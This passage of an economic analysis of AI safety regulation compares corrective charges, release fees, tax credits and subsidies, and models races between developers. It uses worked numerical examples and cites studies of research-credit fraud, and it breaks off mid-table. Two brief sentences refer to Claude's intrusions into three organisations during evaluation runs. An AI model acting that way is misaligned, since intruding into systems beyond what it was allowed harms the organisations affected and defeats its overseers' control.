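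Kaplow and Shavell object that Weitzman's case for quantities assumes a single fixed tax rate. If the tax instead follows expected harm at every level, a firm that knows its own costs will choose the right level, whether those costs are high or low. The charge for risk at release in the worked example is a tax of this kind. Weitzman left out such taxes because he thought complicated signals were expensive to draw up and hard to understand.

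This argument does not justify the uncorrected charge before harm in the testing model. Kaplow and Shavell want the firm to act on its private knowledge of costs because that knowledge leads it to the right choice. In the testing model, the developer's private information is its optimism about what the test will show, and the regulator thinks this optimism is mistaken.

### Menus of contracts

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules when the people who must follow them have private information. A classic problem is how to regulate a monopoly that knows its costs better than the regulator does. In Baron and Myerson's (1982) *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, the regulator sets prices and subsidies based on the costs the firm reports. The firm could lie, so the regulator must account for its incentive to do so when setting them.

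Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added the problem that the regulator can't observe how hard managers work to reduce costs. Oxera's *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2018) describes their solution as a menu of contracts that split costs between the firm and its customers in different proportions. Lecture slides from ISEG, a Lisbon business school, give a simple version with two options, a demanding price cap and a contract that follows the firm's costs. A low-cost firm may choose the cap, while a high-cost firm can take the other contract and stay in business.

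The same idea applies to a regulator that pays for safety work. Suppose a unit of work costs a low-cost developer $1 million and a high-cost developer $2 million. The regulator doesn't know which type it faces and thinks both are equally likely. The first unit is worth almost $6 million to society, and each further unit is worth $0.1 million less than the one before. A fully informed regulator would buy 50 units from the low-cost developer for $50 million, or 40 units from the high-cost developer for $80 million.

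If the regulator offers both contracts without knowing the developer's costs, a low-cost developer will pretend to have high costs. It can do 40 units for $40 million, collect $80 million and keep $40 million. To persuade it to do 50 units instead, which cost it $50 million, the regulator has to pay $90 million. The extra $40 million is an information rent, a profit the developer earns only because the regulator can't see its costs.

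The regulator can reduce this rent by making the other contract less attractive. If it wants to maximise the value of safety work minus what it pays, it should offer the following menu.

| Contract | Payment | Profit if work costs $1 million a unit | Profit if work costs $2 million a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | $80 million | $30 million | −$20 million |
| 30 units | $60 million | $30 million | $0 |

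The low-cost developer is indifferent between the contracts, so a token extra payment makes it choose 50 units. It keeps a rent of $30 million. The high-cost developer does only 30 units, although 40 would be better for society. The regulator accepts that loss because asking the high-cost developer for more units would increase the low-cost developer's rent.

A regulator pays developers for information about their costs because the right amount of safety work is higher for a developer that can do it cheaply. In the model of testing, by contrast, the right test size depends on the regulator's beliefs, not the developer's, so the regulator has no reason to pay developers to reveal theirs. Guerreiro and colleagues say the test is meant to produce information that neither side has, not to sort developers into types.

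Simple limits can also be the best choice when only the firm knows its costs. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell study Baron and Myerson's problem when the regulator can neither pay nor tax the firm. They give conditions under which an ordinary price cap is the best policy.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The newest version of the testing model starts with a finished system. In the version revised in 2024, the developer also chose how innovative to make the system, and the harm from more innovative systems was more uncertain. Testing and approval still led to the right decision about each system, but under plausible conditions developers built riskier systems than the regulator wanted.

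Developers have little reason to believe a regulator that threatens to reject every system that is too ambitious, because once the money is spent, society gains from approving any system that turns out to be safe enough. The first version of the work, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo (2023), concluded that neither approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient. When testing is cheap, it favoured combining tests with liability for harm. The stronger conclusion of 2026 therefore applies much more to deciding what to do with a system than to deciding what to build.

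The model also has only one developer. Rivals may change how carefully each developer acts, and if the harm depends on the total number of users, the right limit for one developer depends on how much the others sell. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a tax has the same problem, because a firm that shares responsibility for harm can't know its exact rate until the others have acted. But Weitzman finds that prices become more attractive as the number of firms with independent costs grows, because the firms that can do the work cheaply do more of it.

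In the economic model, harm comes from selling licences, so limiting the number of users limits the harm. Such a limit would not have prevented Claude's intrusions into three organisations, because those happened during evaluation runs. The release must also be reversible. If it isn't, for instance because anyone can download and copy the AI model, the regulator can only allow it or forbid it from the start.

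A developer may be optimistic because it knows something about its system that the regulator doesn't, a possibility the model leaves out by treating disagreement as fixed. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charges after harm work well when developers know substantially more than the regulator and disagree with it little. The model also assumes that test results are public and reliable, whereas a real developer may try to influence what the regulator learns.

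The most important assumption is that the regulator's beliefs define what is best for society. Suppose the developer that puts the chance of harm at 2% is right and the regulator, which puts it at 40%, is wrong. Immediate release to everyone would then have an expected net benefit of $5.9 billion over the two periods. Testing and approval would produce only about $2.5 billion, mainly because the regulator would withdraw a probably harmless system whenever the test revealed nothing. The regulator's error would also affect a charge imposed before harm, but not one imposed afterward.

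A regulator that doubts its own estimate can compare the two possible mistakes. In the example, wrongly limiting the release costs society $3.4 billion, while relying on the charge after harm costs about $73 billion if the optimistic developer is wrong. The limit is the better choice as long as the regulator thinks there is at least a 5% chance that its own estimate is correct. This threshold is so low because the possible harm from a licence is 40 times its price, and it would be higher for a system that could do less damage.

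## Is it better to charge for risk or to pay for safety?

A regulator could pay developers for safety work instead of charging or fining them and, in theory, get the same amount of it from each developer. But a subsidy makes developing AI cheaper and a charge makes it more expensive, so the two policies lead to industries of different sizes.

### The same spending in a different industry

In the worked example, an accident costs the developer $1,000 million and everyone else $5,000 million. Suppose the regulator charges nothing for accidents but refunds a share s of safety spending. The developer now minimises

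(1 − s) × x + 100 × e^(−x/50)

When a share s of its safety spending is refunded, the firm pays only 1 − s million dollars for another million dollars of safety work, so it keeps spending until x = 50 × ln(2/(1 − s)). With a refund of five-sixths, it spends $124.2 million, the same as under the corrective charge. Five-sixths is the share of the harm that falls on outsiders, 5,000 out of 6,000. The regulator can therefore set the right refund rate without knowing the curve that links spending to risk, as it can with a charge.

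The developer's total costs differ, though. Under the subsidy, it pays $20.7 million for safety and expects to lose $8.3 million of its own money in accidents, for a total of $29 million. Under the charge, it pays the full $124.2 million and expects to lose $50 million, for a total of $174.2 million. Safety and accidents cost society $174.2 million in either case. A developer whose project is worth $100 million before these costs would therefore drop it under the charge but go ahead under the subsidy, leaving society $74 million worse off.

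The subsidy even attracts projects that nobody would start without it. With no policy, a developer's costs are $84.7 million, so it would not start a project worth $50 million, but the refund would make that project worth starting.

Suppose developers across an industry are considering 100 projects, with values spread evenly between zero and $400 million. The net benefit in the table is the value of the projects that go ahead, minus their safety spending and all expected harm.

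| Policy | Minimum value for a project to go ahead ($ million) | Projects that go ahead | Expected accidents | Net benefit to society ($ billion) | Net payment to the state ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 79 | 3.9 | −7.3 | 0 |
| Refund of five-sixths | 29.0 | 93 | 0.8 | 3.7 | −9.6 |
| Charge of $5,000 million per accident | 174.2 | 56 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Refund plus a fee of $145.2 million per release | 174.2 | 56 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 2.4 |

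The refund prevents most of the accidents that would happen if regulators did nothing. It still leaves over 60% more accidents than the charge, because more projects go ahead and each carries the same risk.

Adding a fee for each release solves this problem. The fee recovers the $103.5 million refund and adds $41.7 million for the harm that outsiders can still expect. Tsoy similarly notes that a regulator could finance part of a subsidy by taxing the companies in the market. But the regulator can't set the fee without estimating the remaining harm, which it didn't need to do for the refund.

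These figures count only what a project is worth to its developer. Suppose a project is worth $100 million to its developer and another $90 million to users, beyond what they pay. The project would be worthwhile for society, but the charge would stop it.

One clear advantage of a subsidy over a charge is that it works on a developer that can't pay for the damage it causes. The developer that could pay at most $2,000 million after an accident spent only $89.6 million on safety, but it spends the full $124.2 million if the regulator also refunds half of its safety spending. However, a subsidy doesn't correct a developer's optimism about risk. A developer that thinks accidents are half as likely as they are spends $89.6 million under either the five-sixths refund or the $5,000 million charge.

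All this assumes that developers do not react to one another. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) found that when they do, subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than the others can often be harmful.

### Public cost and political support

Under the five-sixths refund, the state pays $103.5 million per release, including $28.9 million for work the developer would have done anyway. The taxes that fund the refund also discourage work and investment elsewhere. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 20 cents, raising the $9.6 billion in the table cancels about half of the subsidy's net benefit.

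Actual proposals are much smaller. In 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the US Congress for a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. In the example, a 25% credit would raise safety spending from $34.7 million to $49 million and reduce the chance of an accident from 5% to 3.75%. It would cost the state $12.3 million per release, including $8.7 million for safety work the developer would have done anyway.

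According to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), a company would have to exceed its previous year's spending to qualify for the credit. If the credit covers only the increase, the first year's cost in the example falls to $3.6 million. But this year's spending then becomes next year's baseline, so a developer that spends an extra $1 million gains $250,000 in credit now and loses $250,000 next year. At an interest rate of 10%, its net gain is worth about $23,000 today. If the credit instead covers all of a company's spending whenever the total exceeds last year's, the company can collect it by spending one dollar more each year.

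Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposes two other safeguards. Companies would have to publish a safety policy covering risk assessment, incident response and human oversight, and the credit would expire after ten years so that Congress would review it.

American tax law already subsidises research in general. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) calls research the most favoured type of investment in the federal tax code. Companies can deduct its cost immediately and claim a credit of 20% or 14%, depending on the method they choose. These rules treat safety research the same as research that makes models more capable, so they give developers no reason to shift money between them.

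Politicians may still prefer subsidies to penalties. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that American lawmakers see AI as a race with China and resist anything that might slow American companies. They can pass a tax credit without restricting anyone. Arbel also thinks that subsidies can give more influence to people inside a laboratory who already argue for caution, and that the research subsidies fund would help regulators write better rules later.

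Arbel sees little downside to such measures, which is roughly right for a modest credit. The 25% credit would lower a developer's costs from $84.7 million to $74.3 million, so it would attract only two or three more projects out of the 100. Expected accidents would fall from 3.9 to 3.1. Industry growth becomes a serious problem only when the subsidy is large enough to substitute for a corrective charge.

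The US Senate can pass budget measures, including taxes, with a simple majority. Faivre and Cen think this makes an AI tax more realistic than many other regulations. A tax credit could pass the same way, and Americans for Responsible Innovation tried to use this route. Faivre and Cen also warn that lobbying could fill an AI tax with exemptions, because AI companies are rich and well organised while the people who would benefit from the tax are scattered.

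### Combining rewards and penalties

The fullest proposal for using the tax system in this way comes from two law professors at the University of Alabama. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel) combines research credits, credits for customers who buy safe AI products, escalating penalties for companies that miss safety standards, and public research funded by those penalties. The published version, *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel), estimates that laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times as much on more capable systems as on safety.

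Their model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Regulators have since approved hundreds of such drugs. Arbel argues that the companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. AI developers are in a similar position. But the act also gave each new drug seven years without direct competition, so the tax credit can't explain all of the approvals.

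The customer credits would reward a certified result. Arbel gives the example of a 10% credit on every token (the units of text that a language model processes) that a business buys from a certified provider. Suppose this lets a provider charge 10% more, and that certification requires the $124.2 million of safety spending. Complying costs the developer a net $47.9 million before counting the higher price, so it will seek certification if its sales exceed about $480 million. A developer with sales of $10 billion would comply too, but the state would give up $1 billion for the same safety work. The credit also increases AI use by making it cheaper.

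This approach has the advantage of also reaching foreign developers. Arbel notes that manufacturers in Korea and Japan redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits, without any international agreement.

The proposal's penalties include taking back earlier tax benefits from a developer whose system fails badly. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, in a review of the proposal, describes these penalties as Pigouvian. But taking back a subsidy comes close to a corrective charge only if the subsidy is very large. Recovering the whole five-sixths refund after an accident would cost the developer $103.5 million, about 2% of the external harm, so the proposal's direct surcharges would have to supply most of the deterrence.

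### What to tax or subsidise

A regulator also has to choose the tax base, which is the quantity being taxed. Faivre and Cen want a base that officials can verify from records. For a corrective tax, the base should also be closely tied to the harm, and the taxpayer should be able to reduce it. These aims conflict in AI because the quantities that are easiest to count have little to do with how carefully a company works.

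| Base | What a developer can do to pay less or receive more | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Use fewer computing operations or move them abroad | Careful and careless developers pay the same rate |
| Tokens sold | Sell less, or steer customers to untaxed services | Misses training and internal use |
| Revenue or profit | Earn less or report profits elsewhere | Doesn't target any particular harm |
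| Assessed risk | Lower the estimated risk | Only as good as the estimate |
| Safety spending | Spend more or relabel other costs | Rewards effort that may achieve nothing |
| Verified results | Do better on the chosen tests | Ignores dangers the tests miss |

A tax on computation can't replace a subsidy for safety work, but like the release fee in the example, it can offset some of the extra projects that the subsidy attracts.

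Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing tokens at the point of sale, mainly to replace government revenue that automation might erode. They consider a computation tax just as easy to audit but more likely to hold back innovation. Counting tokens is not trivial, because the same sentence contains different numbers of tokens in different models and languages, and only the provider sees the whole process that produces an answer. Irwin and colleagues would therefore have the companies that supply the computing power check the count.

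Whether a tax on sales makes sense depends on where the harm arises. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing use when harm grows with use, and taxing production when making the system is itself dangerous or a release is hard to reverse. Claude's intrusions happened during evaluation runs, which no customer bought, so a tax on tokens sold would not have applied to them.

Taxes on unusually high profits would fall on the companies that gain most from powerful models. Faivre and Cen consider these taxes for catastrophic risks, which are hard to trace to a particular product, but acknowledge that the taxes don't put a price on any particular harm. A tax on models above a certain size would be more specific, though companies could restructure to stay below the limit.

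Small differences in what a penalty or subsidy is based on can greatly change how firms respond. Faivre and Cen compare two tax credits for AI companies that compensate the writers and artists whose work they train on. A credit based on the total amount paid may lead a company to sign a few large licensing deals, while one based on the number of people paid gives it a reason to make many tiny payments.

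A credit for safety spending has the same difficulty, because someone must decide which costs count. The Bloomberg Tax opinion column *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* warns that current American R&D credit rules may leave out computing capacity that a company reserves in someone else's data centre. A safety credit with this gap would favour work that uses staff over work that uses chips, regardless of which reduced risk more.

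### What happens to work that nobody measures

Subsidising verified results avoids paying for useless effort, but it changes how a developer divides its effort. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks, a stronger reward for those tasks can draw effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or creative thinking.

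Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers. Some improve the model's score on a safety test, and the others look for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The benefit of each kind of work equals the square root of the number of people doing it. The developer initially values both kinds equally, so it assigns 50 people to each, for a total benefit of √50 + √50, or about 14.1.

The regulator now pays for higher test scores, which doubles the developer's return on that work. The developer moves 30 people, so that 80 work on the test and 20 look for unknown dangers. The test score rises by 26%, but the total benefit falls to √80 + √20, or 13.4. If attackers exploit whichever side is weaker, the loss is much greater, because the benefit of the weaker side falls by 37%, from 7.1 to 4.5.

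This happens because the developer has a fixed number of researchers. If it could hire as many as it wanted at a constant cost, it would put 200 people on the test and leave the other 50 where they were. In Holmström and Milgrom's result, a reward for one task diverts effort from another only when more work on the first makes work on the second more costly. Specialised researchers are hard to hire quickly, and the chips they use are also needed for building and selling models, so diversion is a danger, at least in the short run. The danger would be smaller if work on the test also helped researchers discover new problems.

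Employers in this position can use weaker rewards or give measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A regulator can also charge for actual harm. The charge rewards any precaution that prevents harm, including ones the regulator has never heard of, whereas a subsidy rewards only the precautions it lists. This is a strong reason to prefer the charge when the developer can pay it and agrees with the regulator about the risk.

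Arbel cites studies showing that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capabilities. Rewarding those scores would therefore partly pay developers for building more capable models. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that a company might pass the test while changing little about the underlying risk.

### Evidence from research subsidies

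Governments have subsidised research for decades, and companies have responded both by doing more research and by overstating it in their accounts. China's InnoCom programme cuts profit tax for companies that report enough research spending relative to their sales. From 2008, qualifying companies paid 15% instead of 25%. The threshold was 3% of sales for large companies, 4% for medium ones and 6% for small ones.

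This gives companies just below the threshold a strong incentive to report more research spending. A large company with sales of 1,000 million yuan, a profit of 100 million and research spending of 29 million is one million short of the 3% threshold. If it reports one million more in research, it saves about 10 million in tax.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax returns to study how companies reacted. Many reported just enough research to qualify. The researchers estimate that in 2011 the programme raised research spending by 25% at large companies, 17% at medium ones and 10% at small ones. But Chinese companies record research as part of their administrative expenses, and their other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same thresholds, so some had evidently relabelled ordinary costs as research. Using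 a model, the researchers estimate that this relabelling accounts for 24.2% of reported research.

They also found that an ordinary credit, which pays the same percentage on all research, works better than the programme when companies have little incentive to relabel. When relabelling is common, a threshold can work better, because fewer companies qualify and the authorities can check each one more thoroughly. A larger tax cut attracts less productive companies with stronger motives to relabel.

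British evidence on real innovation is more encouraging. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) studies a change in the company-size limit for a generous research tax relief. Companies just below the limit qualified, while otherwise similar companies just above it did not. The relief increased research spending and patents for up to seven years. Patents are more convincing evidence than reported spending, because a company can't produce an invention by moving costs between accounts. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also adjusted for patent quality, and found that companies working on related technologies became more innovative too.

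An earlier version, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2016), estimated that a 1% fall in the after-tax cost of research increased research by about 2.6%. It attributed this large response to the companies being fairly small and short of money. The largest AI developers can raise billions, so a similar credit would probably change their spending by less.

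The UK's research tax reliefs also lost a lot of money to wrong claims. TaxWatch's *The SME R&D tax relief scheme* reports that error and fraud in the relief for small and medium-sized companies reached about 25% in 2021–22. Across all research reliefs, the rate fell from 17.6% that year to 9.9% the next, after the authorities tightened the rules and checked more claims, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). Azets' *HMRC annual report 2025-26* puts the overall rate at 6.4% for 2023–24, with 11.1% in the scheme for smaller companies and 3.2% in the other main scheme, which large companies use. These figures include honest mistakes, so they don't measure relabelling alone. But they show that a subsidy can produce real innovation and many bad claims at the same time, and that enforcement helps reduce the bad claims.

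### Safety work that also improves the product

Relabelling product work as safety work would be easier in AI than in most research. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and a better product, so a developer could honestly describe the work either way. The list of eligible research from Americans for Responsible Innovation covers eight areas, including data privacy, governance and transparency as well as security and alignment. Eyal and Arbel also want to start with broad categories that officials can verify, then refine them later. They argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research.

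A credit can miss the most valuable work even when developers make no false claims. Suppose a developer can choose among three projects that each cost $10 million and qualify as safety research.

| Project | Return to the developer ($ million) | External harm prevented ($ million) | Without a credit | With a 25% credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions more reliably | 12 | 2 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
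| Detecting misuse | 8 | 5 | Dropped | Goes ahead |
| Preventing rare disasters | 2 | 40 | Dropped | Dropped |

The credit wastes $2.5 million on the project that improves instructions, since the developer would have done it anyway. It leads the developer to take on misuse detection but not disaster prevention, which is worth the most to society. Disaster prevention would need a credit of 80%, and at that rate the developer would also carry out projects that earn it $2 million and prevent no harm. A charge equal to the external harm would make all three projects worthwhile for the developer, because each would lower the charge by the amount of external harm it prevents.

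A higher subsidy rate for work with little commercial value would help, but it would also give developers more reason to cheat. A developer that relabels $1 million of ordinary research as qualifying work would gain $250,000 under a 25% credit but $833,000 under a five-sixths refund.

Arbel calls it economically irrational for companies to design elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research, because they already invest as much as they want in capabilities and a scandal would damage their reputation. This is persuasive about diversion, but a developer can relabel expenses without changing its research plans or designing an elaborate scheme. The Chinese companies mostly seem to have put ordinary expenses in a different category and kept the tax saving as profit.

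The problem is easier to manage because there are few frontier developers. A specialised agency could examine every large claim, much as the Chinese authorities could concentrate on companies that applied for the lower tax rate. Requiring developers to publish the research, as Americans for Responsible Innovation propose, would let outside experts judge whether it was related to safety. Some security research is too sensitive to publish, so the agency would have to review it confidentially.

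Even if every developer paid in full for the harm it caused, there would still be a reason to subsidize safety research that is published, because other developers benefit from it too. Suppose a new safety technique costs $10 million to develop and would prevent $4 million of expected harm at each of five developers. It is worth $20 million to society, but a developer that shares it freely saves only $4 million in its own accident costs and charges, so it would need a subsidy of 60% of the development cost to go ahead. Arbel suggests patents as an alternative, with a duty to license the technique to rivals at a reasonable price. The state could also use the revenue from charges to commission the work from independent researchers, as Eyal and Arbel propose. The state would then decide what they study, and wouldn't have to work out afterwards which part of a developer's research budget had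 been for safety.

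## How does competition between developers change their response?

A developer that spends time and computing power on safety may fall behind a rival that doesn't. The earlier examples left this out because each developer chose its spending without considering rivals. In a race, a penalty has to outweigh the value of being ahead as well as the cost of the safety work.

### A race between two developers

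Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth $100 million, such as the profits from leading the market. Working carefully costs $5 million. If both work carefully or both cut corners, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts corners, its chance rises to 75%. The table shows what a developer can expect to earn.

| Developer's choice | Rival works carefully ($ million) | Rival cuts corners ($ million) |
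|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 45 | 20 |
| Cut corners | 75 | 50 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer earns $30 million more by cutting corners. It saves $5 million on safety and gains $25 million from the better chance of winning. The expected fine must therefore exceed $30 million, six times the cost of safety. A regulator that looked only at the cost of compliance might think $6 million was enough, and both developers would ignore it. In general, the condition is

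expected fine > cost of safety + prize × increase in the chance of winning

The fine has to grow with the prize. If the prize were $1 billion, the expected fine would have to exceed $255 million, even though safety would still cost only $5 million. In the original example, a regulator that catches one breach in four needs a fine of over $120 million, which is more than the prize.

A corrective charge can also be too small. Suppose a developer saves $5 million by skipping safety work, which causes outsiders $20 million of expected harm. Society would be better off if the developer did the work, but the developer gains $30 million by skipping it, because it also takes $25 million of prize money from its rival. A charge equal to the $20 million harm doesn't outweigh that gain, so the regulator has to add the $25 million to the charge. If the harm to outsiders is above $30 million, the ordinary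 charge is enough. The calculation assumes that speed has no value to society. If users benefit from getting better AI sooner, the addition should be smaller.

Refunding the cost of safety does even less. Even with a full refund, a careful developer facing a careful rival would earn $50 million, compared with $75 million if it cut corners. Paying developers only if they work carefully can succeed, but each payment must exceed $30 million. The state would then pay over $60 million for $10 million of safety work, whereas a fine that deters both developers from cutting corners would cost it only the enforcement.

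In *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu compare similar measures in a more detailed model of a race. They find that subsidies for developers that an auditor certifies as safe, or penalties for those that fail the audit, work better than discounts on safety research. A certified developer receives a subsidy on all its spending, but only if it will still meet the safety target after receiving the money. Without that condition, a developer that looked safe beforehand could use the money to race.

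Developers may even want the penalty if cutting corners could destroy the prize for both of them. In the table, a fine that makes both work carefully costs each of them $5 million. But suppose each developer that cuts corners adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that destroys the prize. If both cut corners, each expects only $40 million, less than the $45 million each expects if both are careful. Cutting corners still gains a developer $22.5 million whatever its rival does, so neither will stop alone. An expected fine above $22.5 million would make both work carefully, which leaves both better off and means neither has to pay the fine.

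If each careless developer added more than 40 percentage points to the chance of such an accident, both would work carefully without a fine. If each added more than 5 points, they would jointly prefer that both work carefully. Between 5 and 40 points, both would want a rule requiring careful work, but neither would follow it voluntarily.

### A rival beyond the regulator's reach

Now suppose the figures in the original table apply again, and the regulator can fine only one of the two developers. A large enough fine makes that developer careful, but its rival keeps cutting corners. The rival's chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%, and the regulated developer's expected profit falls from $50 million to $20 million.

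If the danger comes from whichever system wins, the fine on one developer reduces the chance of a careless winner only from 100% to 75%, while a fine on both would reduce it to zero. If each developer's work is equally dangerous whether or not it wins, the fine on one removes half the danger.

The regulated developer would pay up to $30 million to move out of the regulator's reach. If its other costs exceed $20 million, it will drop out and the careless rival will certainly win. A subsidy of just over $30 million for careful work would keep it in the race, but the rival would still have a 75% chance of winning.

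The regulator may also be able to influence the rival by excluding a careless winner from its market. Cutting corners against a careful opponent earns the rival 75% of the remaining prize, while careful work earns it $45 million. The rival will therefore work carefully if the regulator's market accounts for more than 40% of the prize. The regulator would have to find out how a foreign developer worked and be willing to keep the leading model out of its own market.

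### How much of the race comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much each motive contributes to the race. The model follows three developers from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research, while 5% goes to safety. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all three stand to gain. Finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

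Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a developer accepts it. The required reduction is

r + (N − 1) × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, N is the number of developers (three), κ is the 7.5% advantage from a one-month lead, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain (one half). Impatience contributes 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.5 points come from each developer ignoring the danger it creates for the others. The contest for the prize contributes 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3%. Under a rule that bound all three developers, a reduction of only 0.25% would justify the delay.

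The racing developers put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule for the industry, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If each developer took into account all the danger from its own work but still competed for the prize, the chance would be 33%. If the prize no longer depended on speed but each developer still ignored the danger to the others, the chance would be 12%.

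These results suggest that charging each developer for the danger it poses to its rivals could prevent much of the risk without stopping the race, provided that the regulator collects the charge before any catastrophe.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe in the race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that developers put half their computing power into research, and this choice partly explains the contest's large role. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over both orders of removing the two motives. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe is 25%. If the chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest would make the developers race at the assumed speed.

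Requiring more safety work also leaves the reward for winning the race unchanged. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the developers increase capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Adding a common limit on capability research at the same safety share would lower the chance to 4%.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that the accord could reduce risk by increasing safety effort but would not slow the race.

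### Cheaper computing power and the number of competitors

In the single-developer example, a tax on computing power had no effect on safety spending. It can have one in a race, because developers buy less computing power and may divide it differently. Jensen and colleagues describe each developer's choice with two equations:

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

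Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. A developer's chance of winning depends on its performance relative to its rivals. A and B measure how productive safety work and performance work are, while α and β measure how well each responds to more computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

If a developer doubles both uses of computing power, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both one half and the odds start at 9 to 1, a 90% chance of safety. That chance falls to 86% if θ is 2 and rises to about 91.5% if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that raising the price of computing power for identical developers improves safety only when θ is greater than α/β. A regulator would need to know whether this condition holds before taxing chips, but there is much less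 research on how safety responds to computing power than on how performance does.

Giving one developer cheap computing power can also make the race less safe. A modest discount may lead the rival to neglect safety to catch up. A very large discount can make the race almost perfectly safe, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford both performance and safety. That result assumes the winner wants only to beat its rivals. A developer that values faster progress for its own sake might keep racing after its rivals have fallen behind.

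For the same reason, a discount for a more cautious developer can increase risk. Its rival cuts corners to keep up, and the cautious developer may not do enough extra safety work to compensate. Helping the less cautious developer can be better, because the cautious one is less willing to cut corners when it falls behind. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the less cautious developer thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to help the cautious one.

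Jensen and colleagues tested these results numerically for many combinations of assumptions but did not prove them in general. Their model also assumes that developers can't enter or leave the market. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, they conclude that changing prices alone is not especially promising, and that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

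The number of competing firms can also determine whether extra resources raise or lower the risk from AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below a critical number of firms, winning the race has positive expected value and the extra resources reduce the risk. Above that number, winning has negative expected value, but firms race anyway and the extra resources increase the risk.

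A firm may join such a race even if the winner loses money on average. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm $100 million, including any that stayed out, and the winner collects $100 million if there is no catastrophe. The winner then loses $20 million on average. But if four other firms are racing, a firm that stays out expects to lose $60 million. Joining gives it a one-in-five chance of winning and reduces its expected loss to $52 million, provided that its entry barely changes the risk.

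This could explain why AI executives ask for regulation while spending heavily on the race. Bueno de Mesquita said that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety (UChicago Harris, 2026). Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A subsidy that reduces risk in an industry of a few firms could increase it in a crowded one, so the regulator has to know whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

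Gan also finds that the race becomes riskier with more developers. Each developer puts 11% of its computing power into capability research when there are two developers, 50% when there are three and 95% when there are four. This calculation divides a fixed amount of danger among the developers, so each ignores a larger part of it as their number grows. If every new developer instead adds its own danger, each may put less into capability research, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

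In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds the opposite, that extra competitors make the race less reckless. In that model, disaster threatens everyone if dangerous activity exceeds an unknown threshold. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead assume that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and that adding firms shifts the industry's resources toward speed. The case for limiting the number of developers therefore depends on where the danger comes from.

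### When shared danger slows the race

Developers in the two-developer example choose only once, but real developers can watch each other and change speed, so one may hold back because it expects the other to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can respond to each other in this way at any moment. In their model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits.

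Let α be the rate at which a firm's own development at full speed raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's development lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. The outcome depends on the danger of racing, expressed as an equivalent constant risk of disaster:

| Danger of racing | What firms do without intervention |
|---|---|
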